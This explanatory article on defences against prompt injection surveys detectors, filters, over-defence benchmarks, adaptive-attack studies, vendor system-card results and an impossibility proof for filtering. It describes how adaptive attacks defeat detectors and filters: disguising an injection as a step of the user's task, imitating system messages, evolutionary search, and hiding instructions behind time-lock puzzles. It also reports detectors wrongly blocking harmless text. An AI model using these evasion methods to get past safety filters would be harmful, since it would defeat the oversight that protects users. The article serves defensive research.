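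A trained detector learns patterns from examples, so nobody has to write them by hand. Its developers collect thousands of texts, label each as an injection or harmless, and train a model to predict the label. The detector then estimates the probability that a new text is an injection, and the application blocks the text if that probability passes a threshold. Many detectors are small language models that take about a hundredth of a second per text. Because they respond to combinations of words instead of exact strings, they can recognise wordings that nobody listed.

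However, training rewards any feature that separates attacks from harmless prompts, and some words, such as "ignore", are much more common in attacks. A detector can score well by treating that word as a sign of attack. It will then block a programmer who asks whether a warning in some code can be ignored, an error researchers call over-defence.

NotInject, the usual test for over-defence, comes from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), the preprint that became *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Li and Liu picked out words that ranked much higher by frequency in known attacks than in ordinary requests. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words, which left 113 triggers. The researchers had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three, and checked the results by hand.

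Li and Liu compared how existing detectors handled these sentences, other harmless text, and real attacks:

| Detector | Harmless text with trigger words: let through | Other harmless text: let through | Attacks: caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
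| LlamaGuard3 (Meta) | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack, but it let through only 3 of the 339 harmless sentences. LlamaGuard3 let through almost all the harmless sentences but missed most attacks. GPT-4o did well on both but took almost eight seconds per text, about 500 times as long as the small detectors.

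To build InjecGuard, Li and Liu first trained an ordinary detector and then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The retrained detector let through 87.3 per cent of NotInject sentences, up from 64.3 per cent, and caught slightly more attacks.

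That repair did not make the detector reliable across different collections of attacks. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested PIGuard and other detectors on new material. PIGuard wrongly flagged only 0.7 per cent of clean texts, but it missed 70 per cent of attacks on average, catching 97 per cent in one collection and practically none in four others. The researchers' own detector, which reads a language model's internal activity for signs that a text contains an instruction, wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of clean texts and missed 1.4 per cent of attacks. They acknowledge that it may also flag instructions that belong in the data, such as those in a recipe or a manual.

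Meta's second version of PromptGuard has the same difficulty. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised false alarms on 11.5 per cent of 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words each, and on 1.7 per cent when the trigger words were removed. The second version raises far fewer false alarms than the first, but it misses attacks that lack the usual signs. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains a request for a harmful tool call. In one variant, a loud demand to disregard earlier instructions comes before the request. PromptGuard cut this attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 38.6 to 0.1 per cent. When the demand was left out, the same requests succeeded in 33.8 per cent of cases with PromptGuard and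 34.4 per cent without it, because the detector had learned to recognise the demand rather than the harmful request.

Trigger words do not explain every false alarm. The Deepset detector flagged 87.6 per cent of the 113 prompts with the trigger words and 86.7 per cent without them, because it flags most harmless text. Newer models also vary. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6 per cent of those with three, while two other models flagged none. A perfect score on this test is of little use if the model also misses attacks, as LlamaGuard3 does.

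### A filter that can itself be attacked

A large language model used as a filter can itself be attacked by prompt injection, even though it understands text better than a small detector does. To judge whether a document contains an injection, the filter has to read it, so the attacker's words enter its context and can influence its output just as they would influence the model it protects. For instance, an attacker can address the filter directly and try to persuade it that the malicious passage is the clean data it should return.

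DataFilter, whose developers include two of the StruQ researchers, is a serious attempt to build such a filter. It puts an 8-billion-parameter language model in front of the main one. This smaller model receives the user's request and the retrieved data and returns a copy of the data with any injected instructions deleted. The main model works only from the copy.

The filter needs the user's request to distinguish attacks from legitimate commands in a document. For example, an email may contain a to-do list whose commands the reader wants to keep. An early version that did not receive the request stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, but it did so by removing everything that resembled an instruction.

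For training, Wang and colleagues took about 19,000 examples, each with a request and some harmless data. They kept one copy of each as it was and made three more copies with a simulated injection, borrowed from another example. In every case, the right answer was the harmless data alone. Training minimised

loss = −log *p*( clean data | user's request, received data )

where *p* is the probability that the filter assigns to the right answer. Early versions tended to delete an injection and then carry on writing, since language models learn to continue text. The researchers therefore cut some of the harmless data short, so that the filter learned to stop where the data stopped. They also varied the position of the injections, to avoid the mistake that had made SecAlign ignore whatever came last.

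The results on fixed attacks were excellent. The table shows the share of AgentDojo test cases in which the attacker succeeded. PromptArmor, included for comparison, uses a large commercial model to find the injection and then deletes the injected text.

| Attack | Undefended | PromptGuard | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, presented as an urgent instruction | 42.2% | 25.9% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
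| Static, using details about the user and the model | 42.5% | 35.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive, written by the researchers | 15.7% | not reported | not reported | 0.0% |
| Adaptive, evolved by a language model | 100% | 94% | 93% | 83% |

DataFilter did little harm to ordinary work. With no attacker present, GPT-4o completed 79.4 per cent of tasks with the filter and 81.4 per cent without it. The filter added less than 0.6 seconds and a twentieth of a cent per task.

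The researchers wrote adaptive attacks specifically to deceive DataFilter, and almost all of them failed. The attacks may not have been very good, though. On another benchmark, they succeeded in 1.0 per cent of cases, whereas simply adding the injected request to the data succeeded in 3.4 per cent. The evolved attacks were much stronger. A powerful language model with full information about the defence repeatedly rewrote each attack and kept the versions that worked best. Some of the successful ones disguised the injection as a necessary step in the user's own task, which exploits the filter's main advantage, its ability to keep whatever seems relevant to the user's request.

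The attack succeeded against DataFilter in 83 per cent of cases, which was still the lowest rate among the defences Wang and colleagues compared. They call this scenario an unrealistic but useful worst case. Larger adaptive tests have broken other detectors too.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. A company runs it on 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 are malicious.

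| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Let through | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |

The detector raises 10,980 alarms, of which 990 are real. That is 9 per cent, so about ten out of every eleven alarms concern a harmless document. The detector is as accurate as promised, but harmless documents are so much more common that 1 per cent of them far outnumber 99 per cent of the attacks. In general,

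share of alarms that are real = *p* × *t* / ( *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f* )

where *p* is the share of documents that are malicious, *t* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. If only 1 document in 10,000 were malicious, about 1 per cent of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real in the original example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. The best average rate that Zou and colleagues measured was 0.5 per cent.

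How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after them. If the company's staff review every alarm, they will read about ten harmless documents for every attack they find, and they may start to approve flagged documents without much thought. If the application blocks flagged documents automatically, users lose access to 9,990 harmless ones. False alarms disrupt agents more because one task can involve many documents. If each harmless document has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, an agent that reads 20 of them has an 18 per cent chance of at least one interruption.

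Wang and colleagues found that false alarms from DataSentinel, a detector deliberately designed to be very sensitive to injections, cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed without any attack from 81.4 to 36.6 per cent. A false alarm does less harm when the filter removes only the suspicious passage, as DataFilter does, instead of blocking the whole document.

*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes this problem on a much larger scale. Google researchers searched for indirect injections in Common Crawl, an archive of the public web whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages. Simple searches for known phrases mostly returned harmless pages, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection. The researchers therefore used phrase matching only to select candidates. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each suspicious passage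 belonged to the page's overall content, and people checked what remained. This process works for a research project with no deadline, but an assistant that has to summarise a page while the user waits cannot refer each doubtful passage to a person.

### The case for filtering anyway

Defenders of filters reply that most attackers are not researchers with a powerful model and unlimited attempts. If real attacks are crude, a cheap filter that catches them is worth having.

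The evidence from the web supports them so far. Google found pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. It found few injections aimed at stealing data, and these were less sophisticated than the rest. Some sites contained commands to delete the files on a user's machine, but Google considered them unlikely to work as written. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same injection templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling, but signature lists are good at catching copied templates.

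Google's finding is partly circular, because a search that starts with well-known phrases will mostly find attackers who use them. Google acknowledges that its method may miss less common phrases, and the archive leaves out most social media. The number of malicious injections Google detected rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more sophisticated as attackers automate their work.

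Filters also make an attack take more effort. A single plain sentence may be enough against an undefended model, but the sentences that researchers wrote by hand nearly always failed against DataFilter, and the attacks that worked came from an automated search. The 83 per cent success rate does not measure how much effort that search took, which a defender would most like to know. Even a modest effort per target could matter to a criminal who wants to reach thousands of ordinary users, but it is unlikely to deter someone after one company's trade secrets.

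David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they could expose an attack while the attacker is still refining it. David C also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces the risk. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

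Early warning depends on the attacker experimenting on the live system. Several of the detectors described here, including PromptGuard, ProtectAIv2 and DataFilter, are free to download. An attacker who knows which one a company uses can practise against a private copy, and the company's logs will contain none of the failed attempts.

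## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the defence behaves, for example by practising on a private copy of a detector. A static attack comes from a fixed set compiled with no particular defence in mind. Developers have mostly tested their defences with static attacks, and a defence that looks nearly perfect in these tests can fail almost completely against an attacker who adapts.

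### Assuming that the attacker knows the system

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy learns how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and users can change a key in minutes, whereas replacing a cipher system takes years. Modern encryption follows the same rule, with public algorithms. Knowing them barely helps an attacker, who would still have to try more keys than any computer could.

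*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) evaluates defences for language models against an attacker who has a large computing budget and may know exactly how the defence works. The fourteen researchers come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that encryption does.

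Most defences against prompt injection have no equivalent of a cryptographic key, a secret that can be changed to restore security after an attacker learns it. If an attacker finds a wording that gets past a trained detector, the company has to train a better detector, and the attacker can then start work on that one.

The assumption is harsh, since many real attackers know little about their targets. Nasr and colleagues studied whether attackers can break a defence at all, not how much effort it takes. A 95 per cent success rate in their paper could therefore have taken an afternoon or a month to achieve.

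### What a fixed test set measures

Let *S*(*a*, *d*) equal 1 if attack *a* succeeds against defence *d*, and 0 if it fails. For a single target, the two kinds of test measure different things:

static result = average of *S*(*a*, *d*) over the attacks in a fixed set

adaptive result = largest *S*(*a*, *d*) among all the attacks that the attacker can find

An average failure rate is a suitable measure for most uses of machine learning. A program that reads postcodes on envelopes will meet handwriting much like the handwriting in its test set, because people addressing envelopes aren't trying to fool it. An attacker, however, looks for the inputs on which a program fails. If a defence stops 999 of the 1,000 attacks in a fixed set, the static attack success rate is 0.1 per cent, but the adaptive rate is 100 per cent, because the attacker will use the one that works. Even if the defence stops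 all 1,000, the attacker may find another that succeeds.

Fixed sets of attack prompts also become outdated, because they consist of prompts that worked on an earlier model when researchers published them, and developers often train their defences on similar examples.

Over the past decade, researchers in image recognition found that tiny changes to a picture could make a program misidentify it. They published many defences, which others regularly broke with variants of simple, known attacks. A short program could find the necessary changes with little computation, so strong tests were easy to run. Text is harder to search, because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount and a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects. One well-known automated method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues suggest that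 the computation required led researchers back to fixed sets of attacks and to weak automated ones. They consider language-model defences to be tested less well now than image defences were ten years ago.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences. They kept the original papers' tests where they could, added some of their own, and chose the search method they expected to work best against each defence. All their methods run in a loop: the attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the promising ones to produce the next batch.

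In the gradient method, the attacker uses the model's internal numbers to estimate which tokens to change. The researchers found this method unreliable and generally recommend the others. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks and is trained to write more of the kind that score well. The search method imitates evolution, with a language model producing variations on the best attacks so far. The fourth method was a public contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

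The automated attacks had these results. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten mainly against prompt injection.

| Defence | Approach | Success of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text in the prompt | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
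| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | above 90% |
| Model Armor (Google) | Detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Detector with a hidden test | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares | 95% |

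Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The contrast is clearest for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, because Nasr and colleagues tested both defences against static and adaptive attacks themselves. The success rate was as low as 1 per cent with the static attacks that come with the AgentDojo benchmark, and above 95 per cent with the evolutionary search. Prompt sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, but one successful class of attack presented the malicious action as a step that the task required, so the reminder did nothing to discourage it. Contestants found another 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

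StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions in the data, did no better. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2 per cent with AgentDojo's static attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones, the figure that Narisetty and colleagues cite. Most of the attacks on trained models imitated messages from the system, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's source largely by its style.

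When attacking a detector, the search program received the detector's confidence score after each try, which is a lot of help. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary notices about company procedure. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many real notices, and these detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Adding more detectors did not stop the attacks.

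DataSentinel and MELON come closest to having a key, since both rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. DataSentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret string while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the string, because the text has probably diverted it. The attackers got past this check without the secret string by redefining the task in terms very close to the original. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

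MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call must have come from the outside text rather than the user. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no information about MELON. With full details, it found attacks that took effect only in the real run, and it succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Knowing the design raised the success rate by only 19 points, so keeping it secret would have protected few users.

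On a selected subset of scenarios, the contestants broke every defence and the search program broke 69 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates the contestants' advantage, because they count as successful if any one of hundreds succeeded. But it shows that a defence can withstand a good automated attack and still fail against a large group of people.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited flaws in the scoring. They warn against ranking the defences by these percentages, because the tests differed. Zhan and colleagues (2025) had already reached the same broad result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing all eight of the agent defences they tested, with success rates above 50 per cent.

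### When the two tests disagree

Static tests can lead buyers to choose the wrong product because they can overstate some defences' effectiveness more than others'. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) found such a case in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*.

The study tested jailbreaks on two small open models. In the static test, each model received each of 300 harmful requests from a published benchmark once. In the adaptive test, a second language model had up to ten attempts at each harmful goal and saw the replies to its earlier attempts. One defence, the self-reminder, adds a note about the model's safety obligations after the user's message. The layered defence combines that note with spotlighting, then has the model reread its own answer in a fresh context and withhold it if it seems harmful. The table gives the share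 of the 300 goals that the attacker reached.

| Defence | Qwen: static | Qwen: adaptive | Llama: static | Llama: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, spotlighting scored slightly better than the self-reminder in the static test, though the difference could easily be chance. Against the adaptive attacker, spotlighting was almost twice as easy to defeat. Bayoumi and colleagues suspect that an attacker with several attempts can argue a model out of treating a message as mere data, and that a plain statement of the model's obligations is harder to argue against. Spotlighting was also at a disadvantage because its inventors designed it to mark outside text, such as documents and web pages. A jailbreak has no outside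 text, so the researchers had to mark the user's entire message. The reversal is a good reason to distrust static rankings, but not to reject spotlighting for documents and web pages.

The layered defence did best on both models, mainly because of the second reading. On Qwen, spotlighting alone let through 20.3 per cent of the static attacks. The two prompt-based measures together let through 18.3 per cent, and adding the second reading cut that to 9.7 per cent. A check in a separate context helps because that context doesn't contain the attacker's argument. But the check also increased refusals of harmless requests that merely sound harmful, from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama.

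The researchers also tried to find out why ten attempts work so much better than one. On 100 of the goals, they hid Qwen's replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. Against the layered defence, this blind attacker still reached 41 goals, compared with 48 for an attacker that could read the replies and 11 in the static test. Most of the gain therefore came from trying again, and the seven extra goals reached by reading the replies could be chance. Luck plays a large part in any single attempt. When the researchers repeated the full attack with new random numbers, the totals stayed the same, but about a quarter of the individual goals changed from success to failure or the reverse.

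### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Even a small probability of success per attempt, *p*, becomes a large risk if the attacker can keep trying. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of working on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

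The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how one of Anthropic's models held up to repeated attempts in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases at one attempt, 33.6 per cent at ten and 63 per cent at a hundred. Competing models reached rates as high as 92 per cent. The formula predicts something different for Opus 4.5:

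| Attempts | Measured | Independent attempts, same *p* everywhere | 37% of cases immune, *p* = 7.5% in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

At a hundred attempts, the formula predicts almost certain success, yet the attacker failed in more than a third of cases. The most likely explanation is that some cases are harder to attack than others. The last column shows the results if attacks never succeed in 37 per cent of cases and each attempt in the others has a 7.5 per cent chance of success. These results are very close to the measurements, but other mixtures would fit the three measurements about as well, so the 37 per cent is only an illustration. The attempts may also have been similar to one another, so that when one failed, the next was more likely to fail.

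Some targets seem to hold however often the attacker tries. The risk is concentrated in the remaining targets, where it is much higher than the average. In the illustration, an attacker with 50 attempts at a vulnerable target has a 98 per cent chance of success. A company cannot tell from the 4.7 per cent figure which kind of target its own product is.

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt had a 17.8 per cent chance of success. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If the attempts had been independent and the targets alike, an attacker facing no safeguards would have been practically certain to succeed within 30 attempts.

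An attacker can also spread these attempts across many people. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document describing its tests of the model, Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each recipient's assistant had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of obeying, the attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of hijacking at least one assistant. Limiting how often a sender can try the same person would not help, because each recipient would see only one attempt.

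### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

Newer models have resisted injection much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes a test with 129 scenarios in which an agent used a web browser and came across a malicious instruction. The attacker had ten attempts at each. Anthropic ran the test on the bare models and again with "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards for the product. In auto mode, one program inspects incoming text for injections, and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous. These are the results for models that reasoned before answering:

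| Model | No safeguards: attempts that succeeded | No safeguards: scenarios broken | Auto mode: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder reported the zero result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5 did improve a great deal on Opus 4.8, but according to the table, the safeguards account for most of the result. Mythos 5 failed in more than half the scenarios without them and in none with them.

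A result of zero also leaves room for a real risk. Suppose that the attacker would succeed in a share *q* of all such scenarios. The chance of seeing no success in 129 randomly chosen ones is (1 − *q*)^129. To find the largest *q* that the result does not make implausible, statisticians usually set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *q*)^129 = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 0.023

So if the scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would lower that limit to 0.23 per cent, but ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, as the figures for Opus 4.5 show.

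The scenarios were not a random sample. Anthropic selected them and made sure that the agent always saw the attack, which made the test harder than ordinary use, where an agent might never see one. The origin of the attacks may have made it easier in another respect. The September card describes a revised browser test with 110 scenarios, using attacks that came from testing against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then reused these attacks on newer models. Fable 5.1 with auto mode again had no failures, and without safeguards it failed in 10 scenarios. These results are encouraging, but the attacks were developed against an older model and were not adjusted to auto mode.

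How much this matters depends on how well attacks carry over from one model to another. Bayoumi and colleagues found that only 7 per cent of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked on Llama behind the same defence. Two versions of Claude probably have more in common than Qwen and Llama do, so more attacks are likely to carry over between them, but some should still be expected to fail.

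### Contests, and the benchmarks made from them

Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents built on leading models. It has worked with several model developers and the British and American government bodies that test AI to turn the entries into a benchmark of indirect injections. Each attack is meant to cause serious and irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or transferring money. For the version in Anthropic's July card, the builders removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks, across 28 scenarios, that had worked well against several models.

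An attacker with 15 attempts from this collection hijacked Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, was hijacked in 16.5 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 per cent. The Claude models had no special protection against injection, but the other companies' public services may have had some.

The contestants adapted their attacks to the models they faced, but the benchmark replays a fixed set of those attacks. According to Anthropic's September card, models that contestants attacked directly usually do worse on the benchmark, because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic therefore reports scores only for models that were not in the contests. This makes the comparison among the remaining models fair, but it also means that every published score measures resistance to attacks developed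 against other models.

By September the collection had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts had risen with it, from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent. The rate was 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 9.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it was operating a computer through its screen, where the rate was 4.1 per cent, compared with zero in tool use.

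### The same model, a stronger attacker

For coding agents, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its own successes. It has 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In July, 0.56 per cent of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded when the model reasoned first. Gray Swan then built a stronger version and trained it for longer on more varied attacks. The September card reports the results of both versions for models that reasoned before answering:

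| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker, incoming text inspected: attempts | Stronger attacker, incoming text inspected: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

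Opus 5's failure rate rose from very low to nine in ten, and the attacker eventually broke every scenario even when a program inspected the incoming text. This is the strongest evidence that Nasr and colleagues' conclusion still applies to models a year newer than the ones they tested. It is also relevant to the zero success rate that VentureBeat reported in February for attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment with no safeguards, because such a figure depends at least as much on the attacker as on the model.

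Anthropic says, with some justification, that the new test is highly permissive and does not represent the threats it expects in practice. The attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. The inspection program also cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 by four fifths, which is a real obstacle for an attacker with only one or two chances.

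In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack recorded against Fable 5.1 was actually against an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a separate filter flags the request as possible hacking, which happened to about 64 per cent of requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. The safeguard against hacking had therefore exposed users to prompt injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

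These results do not show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter did not divert requests at random. It may have removed the most aggressive attacks, leaving Fable 5.1 with the milder ones. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also had such a filter, and the attacker beat those models directly as well as through the older model.

Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (2026).

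### Figures from other developers

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained by having models play against each other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones in August 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for its successor, GPT-6 Sol, as 99.99 per cent robustness to direct attacks and 97.13 per cent to indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore still succeed more often than direct ones, which affects agents most because much of the text they process was written by other people.

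OpenAI's test and Gray Swan's rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, indirect attacks succeeded least often against Luna, at 2.94 per cent, followed by Terra at 3.32 per cent and Sol at 3.77 per cent. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0 per cent for Sol, 30.4 per cent for Terra and 43.9 per cent for Luna. OpenAI may have changed the models between the two tests, but a customer who chose the safest model in one test could end up with the least safe in the other.

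Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may be another case where a clean record depends on the tester. PromptArmor, an AI security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of long office tasks is the only known benchmark to record successful attacks on the model. If that is right, the model would have a perfect score on every other known benchmark that tested it. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, just as model developers have an interest in not finding them.

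### What the tests leave out

The best results in the system cards are for complete products with all their safeguards on. A developer who connects one of these models to a company's own email system gets only the model, and has to supply the equivalent of auto mode separately. The figures without safeguards are the relevant ones for that developer, and they vary a great deal by task. The quality of the added safeguards also matters. In Anthropic's earlier browser-use tests of Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded with 8.0 per cent of its attacks on the model without safeguards, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones.

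The injection results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also don't include a false-alarm rate for auto mode. A safeguard that blocked every tool call would let no attacks through too. Auto mode presumably blocks far fewer calls than that, because people use it for daily work, but readers cannot compare its false-alarm rate with those of the detectors that Li and Liu or Wang and colleagues measured.

Mistakes in the test itself can go unnoticed for months. In September, Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had let the models reason first, because a default setting had changed. With the setting corrected, 3.57 per cent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded in the screen-based test without reasoning or safeguards, compared with 0.39 per cent in the July card.

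Human attackers broke every defence in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. Anthropic's system cards before July had included results from a live bug bounty, in which participants attacked the newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model.

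## Is there a proof that filtering must fail?

The filters that researchers have broken so far were particular products or prototypes, so a future filter might still hold. Testing alone cannot show that it will, because tests cover only a tiny part of the texts that a model can receive. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains in terms of logic that only a proof can settle the claim that every input passes a check. Some researchers have tried to prove the opposite, that certain kinds of filter can never be safe for every input. Their theorems rest on assumptions that real products meet to very different degrees.

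### A filter with less computing power than the model

Developers usually put a small, fast filter in front of a large model, because a filter as big as the model would be slow and expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can make reliable filtering impossible. The paper is about jailbreaks, but its argument doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so it should also apply to a malicious document that an agent reads.

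The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation, even for someone with many computers. In a design from 1996, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product along with a starting number. The solver has to square the starting number *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product. With the primes 7 and 11, the product is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings give

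2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Anyone can factor 77, but with primes hundreds of digits long, everyone except the maker seems to need all *t* squarings. Cryptographers believe from long experience that there is no faster way, but nobody has proved it.

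Ball and colleagues show that an attacker can conceal a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle, in a prompt that looks innocent. A model with enough time for *t* steps can recover the instruction and follow it. A filter with much less time can't solve the puzzle, and it can't even distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Stated informally, the theorem is:

*For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.*

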